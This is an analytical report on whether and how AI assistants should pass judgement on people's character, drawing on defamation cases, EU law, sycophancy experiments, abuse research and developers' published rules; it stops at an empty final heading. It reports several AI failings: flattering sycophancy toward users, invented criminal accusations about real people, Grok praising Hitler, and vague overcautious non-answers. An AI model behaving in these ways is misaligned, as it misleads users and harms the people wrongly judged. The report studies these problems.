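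American courts have read "liar" as a claim about an act when the context suggests one. They give vaguer insults more protection. In a 1995 case over a lawyer's attacks on a judge, a federal appeals court treated "dishonest", which appeared in a string of insults, as rhetoric that nobody could prove false. It also protected an accusation of antisemitism because the lawyer had stated the facts behind it, which let readers judge for themselves.

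The law thus gives speakers some reason to prefer the vaguest verdict. "He is a bad person" carries little legal risk because it is hard to prove false, although it needs more support than almost any other judgement of character. "He forged your signature" is legally riskier, even though one document might settle whether it is true. If a developer wrote its rules only to avoid lawsuits, its assistant could end up insulting people freely while avoiding factual claims about what they did.

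### Defamation suits over AI output

Defamation suits over AI output have so far mostly concerned invented facts. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary wrongly included an accusation that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled money. Riehl discovered the error within 90 minutes, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew ChatGPT's faults and had seen its warnings, wouldn't have taken the output as fact, that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had admitted suffering no actual damage.

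The warnings may protect developers less in future. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that the more people trust AI, the harder it becomes to claim that they don't take its answers as fact. She adds that claimants in England and Wales must show serious harm to their reputation, which is hard when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

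In July 2026 Delaware judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss a larger case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 outputs by Google's AI tools, including statements that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. Google says he deliberately misused its tools to produce them, as Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. Adams did not decide whether the outputs were false or whether Google was liable, and she left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later. She considered *Walters* a poor guide at this stage because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence.

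Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Adams listed circumstantial evidence that can help prove this, such as an invented story, a motive to defame, or a refusal to acknowledge a known error. Starbuck says he had warned Google before the 22 outputs appeared. He also relies on an output from Google's AI stating that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google calls that figure unreliable because Starbuck himself argues that the AI makes things up. Adams declined to rule the figure out without evidence, but the output is weak evidence of how many users received the statements.

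One of the 22 outputs goes beyond alleged events and describes Starbuck as an unacceptable risk to children because of a "confirmed criminal record" that he says doesn't exist. Such a judgement can follow reasonably from the facts given and still be baseless if those facts are false.

The Starbuck case was still pending on 15 November 2026, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a survey of five disputes by a Taiwanese outlet that also sells reputation services. The survey found no report of an appeal in *Walters* and no award of damages in any of the five disputes. The table lists the other three and an Illinois case covered in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

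| Dispute | What the AI allegedly stated | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Starbuck and Meta | He took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021 | Settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum |
| Wolf River Electric and Google | Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company | Federal court sent the case back to a state court in January 2026 |
| Brian Hood and OpenAI | He went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed it | Hood dropped his plan to sue by February 2024, mainly because of the cost |
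| James Keene and Google | He was serving a life sentence for three murders, and was "a criminal, not a celebrity" | Judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026; Keene amended his complaint in October |

A German case comes closer to a judgement of character. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* recounts that Google's AI Overview answered a search for a publisher and the word "scam" by saying that the company "is known for dubious business practices". A Munich court found that the AI had confused the publisher with other companies, and issued a preliminary order against Google. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the order.

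None of these rulings decides whether an assistant may call someone dishonest based on true facts the user supplied. *Milkovich* suggests that such an answer would often count as opinion in the United States. In England, the defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. A developer might struggle to use this defence because it would be unclear whose opinion the assistant had expressed.

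### The EU's limits on scoring people

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI to judge people. Article 5 prohibits social scoring, in which an AI system rates people over time by their social behaviour or personality. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that occurs in an unrelated setting or is out of proportion to what the person did. The ban could cover a landlord who refuses someone a flat because an AI system scored that person as unreliable based on their posts about football.

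The same article prohibits AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The legislators tied this ban to the presumption of innocence and wrote that people should be "judged on their actual behaviour". Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Campaigners such as Fair Trials object to the word "solely" because a police force might avoid the ban by adding one other kind of data. The Act also doesn't restrict ordinary conversation. An assistant that answers "Is he a liar?" isn't producing a social score, but a landlord who used it to rate every applicant's honesty from years of messages would be much closer to the prohibited use.

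### Which of these reasons apply to an assistant?

AP's point about evidence applies more strongly to an assistant than to a reporter, because a reporter can phone the boyfriend and ask for the bank letter. This difference is smaller when the person in question is a senator, who has a public record.

How many people read an assistant's judgement depends on who is being judged. An answer about the boyfriend has one reader, though she is the person whose opinion of him matters most. An assistant may give thousands of people slightly different answers about a senator, and no editor or rival newspaper sees them all. The senator can't easily ask for a correction, because he doesn't know what the assistant told anyone.

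That is also relevant to harm to the person judged, the concern behind both defamation law and Wikipedia's policy. A newspaper usually asks its subject for comment before it prints an accusation, but the boyfriend may lose his relationship over an answer he never sees. Impartiality matters more for some labels than for others, because people disagree far more about what makes someone a terrorist than about what makes someone a liar.

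Other reasons for restraint are specific to the institutions. Reuters has correspondents to protect, and NPR wants to keep listeners who would resent the word "lie". An AI company could also lose customers, but that is a poor reason to withhold a well-supported answer from someone who needs it. Psychiatrists seek consent because of their medical role, while most people talk about absent friends without asking permission. But an assistant that diagnosed the boyfriend with a personality disorder would come much closer to what the Goldwater Rule forbids.

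Rule 404 exists because jurors may give a bad past too much weight, a concern that applies only partly here. Experiments would have to show whether language models do the same. The user might overreact as jurors do, but the past can't be kept from her because she described it. She also wants to know how the man will behave next year, whereas jurors decide whether a man did one thing in the past. Family courts face a question more like hers. In custody disputes, American judges hear evidence about a parent's character because they have to decide who will look after the child.

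## What do character verdicts do to the people who ask for them?

The rules of newsrooms and courts mostly protect the person being judged. But a verdict on the boyfriend may also change how his girlfriend sees the quarrel, and a verdict on her may change what she does next. Researchers have tested what happens when an assistant takes a user's side, though they have varied its judgement of acts, not of character.

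### When the assistant takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. In two, people imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed for a quarrel, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, people spent eight turns with a chatbot set up to do one or the other, discussing a real conflict from their own past. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or repair things in other ways.

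| Experiment | Participants | Endorsement's effect on feeling in the right | Endorsement's effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, but participants' sense of being right still rose by 25% and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 10%. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. Knowing that the reply came from an AI made people trust it less but didn't make it less persuasive. One possible reason for the effects is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person less often.

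These figures compare endorsement with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery. The live chat would have given the same result if the flattering chatbot had not changed people's confidence and the critical one had lowered it by a point.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered interpersonal conflicts. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that criticism produced some of the effect in the earlier experiments.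 But both groups may have felt supported, since Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read a neutral reply as mild approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues found longer-term effects mostly on people's relationships in general. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks. At the end, users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, but many people would choose the flattering chatbot. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one, mainly because it seemed to understand them best.

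In all these studies, the chatbot endorsed, questioned or stayed neutral about the user's views and conduct. A reply that called the other person selfish might do more damage, since there is less point in apologising to someone who will never change. It might do less if users discount sweeping claims about a person the chatbot has never met. Neither group of researchers tested this.

### Why do some models blame the storyteller?

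Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, found an apparently opposite bias. They gave four models 131 relationship disputes from the same Reddit forum and asked for a score from 1 (the poster is to blame) to 5 (the others are). They had picked disputes that split human readers evenly, so the human average was 3. GPT-4o averaged 2.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick also leaned towards blaming the poster, while Qwen3 more often blamed the others.

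The models' bias against the author was slight. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the two possible answers, Llama's average rose from 2.71 to 3.05 and its bias disappeared, while GPT-4o's average barely changed.

The choice of disputes explains part of the contrast with the sycophancy research. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. A model that always split the blame would look fair on the evenly divided disputes but far too lenient on these posts.

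The other likely explanation is whom the model was addressing. Liu and colleagues asked it to judge "the author", a third party who would never read the answer. When they told it to imagine being the author instead, GPT-4o's average rose from 2.72 to 3.30 and Llama's from 2.71 to 3.83, so both now blamed the other side. When they told it to imagine being the author's opponent, the averages fell to 1.82 and 2.28. (These averages cover 100 invented personas, which is why GPT-4o's starting figure differs from the one above.)

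This suggests that a model can reach different verdicts on the same dispute depending on whose perspective it takes. If so, the boyfriend might get as sympathetic an answer about the hidden debt as his girlfriend did. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because imagining being someone isn't the same as replying to them.

### What happens outside the laboratory

In Anthropic's study of real conversations, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationship guidance, compared with 9% of all personal guidance conversations. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Pushback from users contributed to this. Across all topics, the rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, and they pushed back most often about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 later had half Opus 4.6's rate on relationship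 guidance in a test built from conversations in which Claude had previously been sycophantic.

For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI*, Harrison Dupré spoke to more than a dozen people who say chatbots helped end their relationships. One man recalled his partner telling him that, according to ChatGPT, he was "not a supportive partner". Several said their spouses had accused them of abuse, which they deny, after long conversations with ChatGPT. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that a girlfriend broke up with him by having ChatGPT explain "what a rat I was". He didn't think he had been one and wasn't very upset.

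These accounts come mostly from people the verdicts went against, many of them in custody battles, and Harrison Dupré accepts that some of the relationships may have been bad. The stories can't establish how often an assistant breaks up a sound relationship, but they show that users sometimes read a private verdict aloud or forward it. The partner can't question the chatbot, which has heard only one side.

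Users disagree about whether they want this support. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) quotes one LGBTQ+ person who complained that chatbots were "too pro-me" and others who valued having their feelings validated. Someone whose family rejects them may struggle to find sympathy anywhere else. But an assistant can take a user's distress seriously without agreeing that the person who caused it is a narcissist.

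### When a pattern needs a name

Being too cautious about judging an absent partner is sometimes more dangerous than judging him too harshly. Suppose a woman describes arguments with a boyfriend who also controls her wages, reads her messages and has driven away her friends. If the assistant replies only that every couple argues and that it has heard one side, she may conclude that nothing unusual is happening.

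People who live with abuse often don't call it abuse. In the 2001 British Crime Survey, researchers asked about specific acts, such as threats and the use of force. Of the people who reported domestic violence in the past year, 64% of the women and 94% of the men didn't think it was a crime. Sherry Hamby and Bernadette Gray-Little (2000) found that women were more likely to call a partner's violence "abuse" when it was frequent and severe. Belle Liang and colleagues (2005) treat recognising the problem as the first stage of getting help, before deciding to seek it and choosing whom to ask.

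There is less evidence that giving people the word makes them safer. Heather Littleton and colleagues (2009) studied students who had experienced rape. Those who didn't call it rape were more likely to have continued a relationship with the man, though staying may also have made them less likely to use the word. A 2015 Cochrane review pooled 13 trials, with 14,959 women, in which health workers asked patients about partner violence. Asking identified more victims, but there was no good evidence that it reduced the violence. People who recognise abuse seem to need practical help as well.

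The advice an assistant gives after a verdict can be dangerous. Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues (2003) compared women killed by their partners in 11 American cities with other abused women. The risk of being killed was about nine times as high when a woman's partner was highly controlling and the couple had separated. Ungless and Sastry (2026), in *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, examined existing collections of conversations with language models and concluded that the models' advice on break-ups puts people at risk, particularly those leaving violent partners. An assistant that tells a woman "He's abusive, so leave tonight" may be right about him and still get her hurt if nobody has asked whether he has a weapon or tracks her phone.

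An assistant can usually help most by naming a pattern of behaviour. The sociologist Evan Stark popularised the term "coercive control" for the way some people dominate a partner through isolation, surveillance and rules about daily life. Since 2015, English law has treated such behaviour as an offence when it is done "repeatedly or continuously" and seriously affects the victim. An assistant can therefore tell the girlfriend that taking her wages, reading her messages and cutting her off from friends are together a recognised form of abuse. She doesn't need to hear that he is a narcissist, which is a claim about his personality and wouldn't help her work out whom to call.

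Controlling people can use the same vocabulary. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd coined the term DARVO for a common response to accusations, in which the accused denies the act, attacks the accuser and reverses the roles of victim and offender. In experiments she and Sarah Harsey published in 2020, people who read such a response found the victim less believable and more to blame. One person Harrison Dupré interviewed had asked her wife not to fight in front of their children. The wife asked ChatGPT about the dispute while driving with the children in the car, and it called the request "avoidance through boundaries".

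An assistant can reduce this risk by asking for details. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* points out that trained professionals probe, clarify and notice gaps, while a chatbot works with what it is given. "What happens if you say no?" is a good question to ask, because someone who is only annoyed by a partner's habits will usually answer it differently from someone who is afraid of their partner.

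Fraud is easier to name without judging anyone's character. A man may have sent thousands of pounds to an online girlfriend who has an emergency each time she is about to visit. The assistant doesn't know who she is, or even whether she exists, but it can tell him that this is how romance scams work and that he should send nothing more until he has met her. Jeremy Burke and colleagues (2022) found that a short video or text about investment fraud made people less interested in fraudulent offers. The effect faded over six months unless they got a reminder.

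### Guilt about an act, shame about oneself

The psychologist June Tangney distinguishes guilt, which is feeling bad about something one did, from shame, which is feeling bad about the person one is. Someone who lied to their sister might feel either. The distinction matters when users ask about themselves because guilt tends to make people want to confess or repair the damage, while shame tends to make them want to hide.

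Shame can also make people defensive. In 1992 Tangney and her colleagues reported that students who were prone to shame were also more prone to anger and to blaming others. Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez (2014) later interviewed 476 jail inmates and checked whether they reoffended in the year after their release. Those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend. Proneness to shame made no overall difference, apparently because it had two opposite effects. Shame was linked to more offending when inmates dealt with it by blaming other people, and to less when they didn't.

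This evidence doesn't show that guilt is always good and shame always bad. The usual questionnaires measure guilt partly by asking whether people would apologise or make amends, so a link between guilt and making amends is to be expected. Colin Leach and Atilla Cidam pooled the research on shame in 2015 and found that it was linked to constructive behaviour when people could still repair the failure or their reputation, and to withdrawal when they couldn't.

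Suppose a user has lied to her sister about money and asks, "Am I a terrible person?" The reply "No, you're a good person" might comfort her, but it could also make her less willing to own up. "Yes" doesn't show her how to put things right. If the assistant replies that the lie was wrong and that she can still tell her sister before the bill arrives, it judges the act rather than her character and shows her that repair is possible.

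Telling users that they aren't bad people can harm some of them if they ask repeatedly, even when the judgement is well founded. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask for this reassurance many times a day. Each answer brings relief that soon fades, and clinicians think the reassurance helps keep the doubt going. An assistant can keep giving it long after a friend would have tired of doing so.

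### Praise for the person

Praise can make people handle failure worse, even though it seems safer than condemnation. Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck (1998) gave ten- and eleven-year-olds some puzzles and told them they had done well, then praised some for being smart and others for working hard. In one experiment, 67% of those praised for intelligence then chose tasks that would make them look clever over tasks they would learn from, compared with 8% of those praised for effort. After a harder set, the children praised for intelligence did worse on a final set. They were also more likely to lie when they reported their scores to another child (38% against 13%).

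Melissa Kamins and Dweck (1999) tested praise that was closer to moral praise. They had 64 children aged five and six act out tasks with dolls, and praised either the child ("you're a good girl") or how the child had done the task. When a later task went wrong, the children who had received personal praise judged themselves more harshly and gave up more readily. Personal criticism had the same effect on another 67 children. Eddie Brummelman and colleagues (2014) found that older children felt more ashamed of losing a computer game if they had received personal praise before they lost, especially if they already had low self-esteem.

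But Yue Li and Timothy Bates (2019) ran three studies with 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13 and found that praise for intelligence didn't harm their performance. The claim that praising ability makes children do worse is therefore shaky, though there is somewhat better support for the claim that it makes failure feel more personal.

Users do ask assistants for this kind of praise. In one conversation that Anthropic describes, a user who wanted approval for their writing eventually asked for an estimate of their intelligence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, answered that it had too little information to judge. The same answer would fit a user who describes a single kind act and asks whether they are a good person.

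### "Cheater" and "helper"

Noun labels can change behaviour when people still have a chance to earn or avoid them. Christopher Bryan, Gabrielle Adams and Benoît Monin (2013) paid people for each head they reported in private coin tosses. Those who read "please don't cheat" claimed more heads than chance would produce, but those who read "please don't be a cheater" didn't. In experiments with 149 children aged three to six, Bryan, Allison Master and Gregory Walton (2014) found that children who were talked to about "being a helper" helped more than those who were talked to about "helping".

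Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues (2020) then looked at what happens when children fail at helping. They asked 139 four- and five-year-olds either "to help" or "to be helpers", and had them run into setbacks such as spilling the milk they were pouring. After failing, those asked to be helpers felt worse than those asked to help, and in a second study they helped less. Failing at one task may make a child who wanted to be a helper wonder whether she is one.

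The best-known experiment on adults is disputed. Bryan and colleagues reported in 2011 that asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout by more than 10 percentage points. Alan Gerber and colleagues found no such effect in a much larger field experiment in 2016, or in another in 2018. Bryan, David Yeager and Joseph O'Brien replied in 2019 that a better analysis of the 2016 data did show the effect. An effect that depends this much on the analysis is probably small or limited to particular elections.

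"Don't be a cheater" also works differently from a verdict. It comes before the act, and the listener can avoid the label by behaving well. A user who asks "am I a cheater?" after an affair can no longer avoid it, so if the answer is "yes", she may see less point in being faithful next time. Robert Kraut (1973) found some support for this among adults who had been asked to give to charity. He called some of the donors charitable and some of the refusers uncharitable. When a second charity asked, the donors he had called charitable gave more than other donors, and the refusers he had called uncharitable tended to give less than other refusers.

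### Do these findings apply to adults talking to an assistant?

The experiments on praise apply least well to AI assistants. A five-year-old has little evidence about her character and hears the verdict from an adult in charge, whereas a forty-year-old has decades of evidence and may dismiss a chatbot's opinion. The experiments involved puzzles and spilled milk, and the researchers usually measured the effects within the hour. None of them compared an assistant that said "you're a kind person" with one that said "that was kind".

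But some adults may take an assistant's verdict more seriously than a friend's. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the flattering chatbots as fair or honest. An adult may also ask when she has unusually little confidence in her own character, such as the night after an affair comes out.

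The research on guilt and shame does include adults, but it mostly measures their lasting tendencies to feel these emotions, so it can't show that one sentence from an assistant moves someone from guilt to shame. The live-chat experiment is closest to ordinary use because adults discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot. It supports telling users plainly when they did something wrong, since those who were told were more willing to put it right.

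## What do AI developers' published rules say?

How an assistant answers "Is he a liar?" depends partly on how its developer wants it to handle moral questions, and several developers publish their rules. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Google and xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, have published shorter rules or system prompts, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation starts. Neither the Model Spec of October 2025 nor the constitution of January 2026 has a section on judging people's character, so readers have to infer what they imply from rules about neutrality, honesty and kindness.

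These documents describe how developers want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, not a claim about how its models already behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely the models follow it.

### OpenAI's rules on neutrality

In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to answer factual questions from reliable evidence. On moral questions, the models should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural views "without taking a stance". But they should clearly say that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

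The question "Is he a liar?" is partly factual and partly moral. The girlfriend's message may contain enough to show whether her boyfriend told her something he knew to be false, but whether that makes him a bad man is a moral question. A model that treated the whole question as moral might give her a survey of attitudes to financial secrecy, which would be useless if he had told her the debt didn't exist. OpenAI's examples of moral questions concern laws and atrocities, so it is unclear how far the rule was meant to apply to private quarrels.

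OpenAI also instructs its models to answer plainly when there is no moral ambiguity. That seems to allow a model to tell a user "hiding the debt from you was wrong", at least if the user shares the rent with the person who hid it. In the same passage, OpenAI warns against "blanket condemnation". It is discussing theories and practices, not people, but "he is a bad person" is a good example of blanket condemnation.

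On sensitive topics, models should also avoid subjective terms unless they are quoting someone or citing a source. If a user asked whether a senator is a racist, a model following this rule would report who has called him one and why. The rule is similar to the report-only policy and Wikipedia's rule on labels, and like them it is little help with questions about a private person such as the boyfriend.

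In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI wrote that it wants to avoid "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a better reason for not judging the senator, whom thousands of users may ask about, than for not judging one man's honesty with his girlfriend.

### How OpenAI's examples treat people

The October 2025 Spec pairs many sample messages with good and bad replies. Several involve someone the user might want judged.

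| User's message | Reply OpenAI approves | Reply OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hates a coworker who types slowly | Sympathy with the frustration | Sarcasm about the coworker's intelligence |
| Asks whether to break up with a man | A question about when the user's feelings changed | "Yes", it's time to move on |
| Has cheated on his girlfriend and asks if she will forgive him | An admission that nobody can predict this, and an offer of help | An assurance that she will if he is sorry |
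| Wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader | The argument, with a reminder that his regime caused millions of deaths | A refusal to write it |
| Asks why one company wants to buy another | Reported and possible reasons, with a note that neither company has confirmed them | One reason stated as fact, or a reply that it's all speculation |

None of the approved replies calls anyone a bad person, but none of these users asked for that. The Stalin reply comes closest, describing parts of his leadership as effective but not necessarily morally good, and supporting this with what his regime did. This doesn't settle how a model should answer "Was Stalin cruel?". The exception for human rights would let the model condemn the purges, and it would then be odd to stay neutral about the man who ordered them.

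The coworker example illustrates a rule against "gratuitous" abuse or negativity towards individuals. Users can override it, for instance by asking the model to make fun of them. An unflattering answer to a direct question isn't gratuitous if there is evidence for it, so the rule doesn't forbid the model from saying "yes, he lies to you about money" about someone who has done so for six years.

The example about the two companies is the best guide to how a model should discuss motives. By the same standard, a model could suggest that the boyfriend was ashamed or afraid of losing his girlfriend, and add that he hasn't explained himself. It shouldn't state one motive as fact or claim that nobody can know.

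The cheating example is the most relevant to users who ask about themselves. OpenAI counts comforting falsehoods as lies, so a model shouldn't tell someone who has had an affair "you're a good person" just to cheer them up. OpenAI's guidance on mental health rules out both judgement and unrealistic reassurance. But it also suggests telling a distressed user that the way they are coping "shows a lot of resilience". Resilience isn't quite a moral trait, but calling someone resilient is still a flattering claim about what they are like, based on one conversation.

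Another guideline tells models not to make personal comments that the user didn't ask for. If the girlfriend mentions that she paid off part of the debt, a model that follows this guideline won't volunteer that she is a generous person.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could affect how models answer a question such as "Why is my boyfriend such a liar?", which assumes that he is one.

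A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Questions about character often fall outside those instructions. The new text groups OpenAI's guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. When a woman asks a model about her boyfriend, the answer affects him too.

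OpenAI also adjusted some default behaviours and dropped most of its detailed style guidance, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The note doesn't list the defaults that changed. The guideline on unrequested personal comments was in the style chapter, so OpenAI may have removed it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the two texts "philosophically and practically similar". His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

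### Anthropic's constitution

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement and less on specific rules. It asks Claude to be calibrated, that is, to express as much confidence as the evidence supports and no more. By that standard, Claude could be far more confident that the boyfriend is dishonest after six years of lies than after one hidden debt.

The constitution also condemns "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. If the girlfriend has described those six years, "relationships are complicated and only you know him" would be a cowardly answer. Claude may still decline to give an opinion, as long as it does so openly. "I don't want to judge his whole character from your messages" is a clear refusal, and she can then ask someone else.

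Anthropic also says Claude should be wary of promoting its own views and should respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. Its reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all in one direction could affect society far more than one person's opinions would. Like OpenAI's reason for neutrality, this is more persuasive for judgements about senators than about users' boyfriends. Claude's opinion of one boyfriend won't make society think alike, but a habit of suspecting boyfriends across many conversations might.

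Anthropic's constitution warns against overcautious behaviour such as moralising when nobody asked and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. The warning about bad intent protects users whose requests look suspicious. Applying it to the people users complain about, who can't explain themselves to the assistant, would be just as sensible, but the constitution doesn't explicitly do so.

### A thousand people with the same question

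Claude usually can't check who is writing to it, so the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choosing the reply that is best across the whole group. Anthropic uses this exercise mainly for requests that could be dangerous, such as a question about which household chemicals not to mix. Most people who ask that are curious or careful, so a helpful answer is the best policy.

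The same exercise can be applied to judgements about people's character. Imagine that 1,000 women write, "My boyfriend lied to me about a debt. Is he a liar?" In the earlier invented example, one report of a lie raised the chance that a man was a habitual liar to 18%. At that rate, about 180 of these boyfriends would be habitual liars, so answering "yes" to everyone would be wrong about roughly 820 men, and answering "no" would be wrong about the other 180.

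Even judging the act needs care, because the report of it may be mistaken. In that example, only 1,260 of the partners' 2,980 reports (42%) were of real lies, 450 by habitual liars and 810 by other men. At that rate, about 580 of the 1,000 women would be mistaken about having been lied to. The true share of reports that are of real lies may be much higher, since the example assumed that partners often misread honest men. But "if he told you he had no debts when he did, that was wrong" is true for all 1,000, and asking what exactly he said is also appropriate for all of them.

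Some of the women may also live with men who control their money or frighten them. Anthropic holds that a rare outcome can determine the best reply if it is bad enough, such as when one sender in a million might use an answer to cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, it is worth asking all 1,000 women how each man reacted when they raised the subject, because answering takes most of them a few seconds and might reveal that a few are in danger.

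A woman who adds the six years of lies belongs to a different group of senders, most of whom probably do have dishonest boyfriends, so the exercise doesn't always favour caution. It does show that a model's mistakes matter more than a friend's, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake a thousand times, while a thousand friends would make different ones.

### Politicians and other contested figures

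On political topics, Anthropic wants Claude to behave like a professional who serves the public. By default it should give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies only where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Claude can therefore state that a senator made a remark, and may be able to call the remark racist if hardly anyone would dispute that description, but whether the senator is a racist will usually count as contested.

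The system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 allows Claude to decline when a user demands a yes-or-no or one-word answer about a contested figure, and to give a fuller answer instead. xAI gave Grok a similar instruction in July 2025, allowing it to ignore a user's required format for answering a subjective political question.

OpenAI handled forced choices differently in October 2025. In one of its examples, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model jokes that it flipped an imaginary coin and landed on "yes". The joke is harmless in an abstract debate, but if the question were whether a named senator is a racist, somebody could post a screenshot of the "yes" that leaves out the coin flip.

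xAI has also had to write a rule for one particular judgement of people. In February 2025, users found that Grok would name Donald Trump when they asked who deserved the death penalty. xAI then had Grok reply that, as an AI, it wasn't allowed to make that choice. This works like a flat ban limited to a single question, and it doesn't stop Grok from calling the same people corrupt or cruel. In July 2025, xAI's published prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line after Grok praised Hitler in public posts, though it later blamed a different set of instructions.

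As of 2025, Google's published approach is for its Gemini app to present a range of views when a user asks for its opinion without giving their own. This makes sense when the user asks about a senator, but Gemini would have to invent the views if the user asked about their boyfriend. Google's guidelines for the app also forbid bullying and malicious attacks on individuals.

### When two rules conflict

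Suppose the girlfriend has described the six years of lies and asks an OpenAI model, "Is he a dishonest person?" Under the October 2025 rule on neutrality, the model should avoid moral stances and subjective terms. But OpenAI also says that deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is lying by omission, and that a hedged right answer is better than no answer. If the model predicts that the man will keep lying, saying nothing would leave her worse informed.

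OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones. The rules on neutrality and on lying have the same level, "user", so the levels don't determine which rule takes priority if they conflict.

A model can avoid much of the conflict by separating its prediction from its moral verdict. It could say, "From what you describe, he has lied to several people for years, and I'd expect him to do it again," which takes no moral stance and tells the user most of what she needs to know. If she still asks whether "dishonest" is the right word, refusing to answer would keep the model neutral but wouldn't help her. OpenAI's guidance on opinions would let the model answer, since it tells models to present a requested opinion as subjective.

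She might also say that she doesn't want to hear his side. Users may override the default of balance, and in one of OpenAI's examples the model agrees to frame things from the user's perspective. But the rule against sycophancy forbids the model to change its stance solely to agree with her. So the model may leave out the case for the boyfriend but may not become more confident that he is a liar, though someone reading the reply may find it hard to tell the difference.

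Other rules have the highest level of authority, "root", so she can't override them. Under one, the model should not make her decisions for her. The model can tell her what to expect from him, but it should leave the choice about breaking up to her, even if she asks it to decide. Another rule requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, and if he were threatening her, preventing harm would take priority over neutrality.

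Claude faces a similar conflict between candour and respect for the user's own reasoning. Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute rule, but Claude can usually decline to give an opinion unless its silence would mislead. Claude could answer, "Yes, on what you've told me, he is dishonest," or it could describe the pattern and say openly that it would rather leave the verdict to her. Both replies comply with the constitution, so she can't tell from reading it which one she will get.

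## How do language models judge people today?

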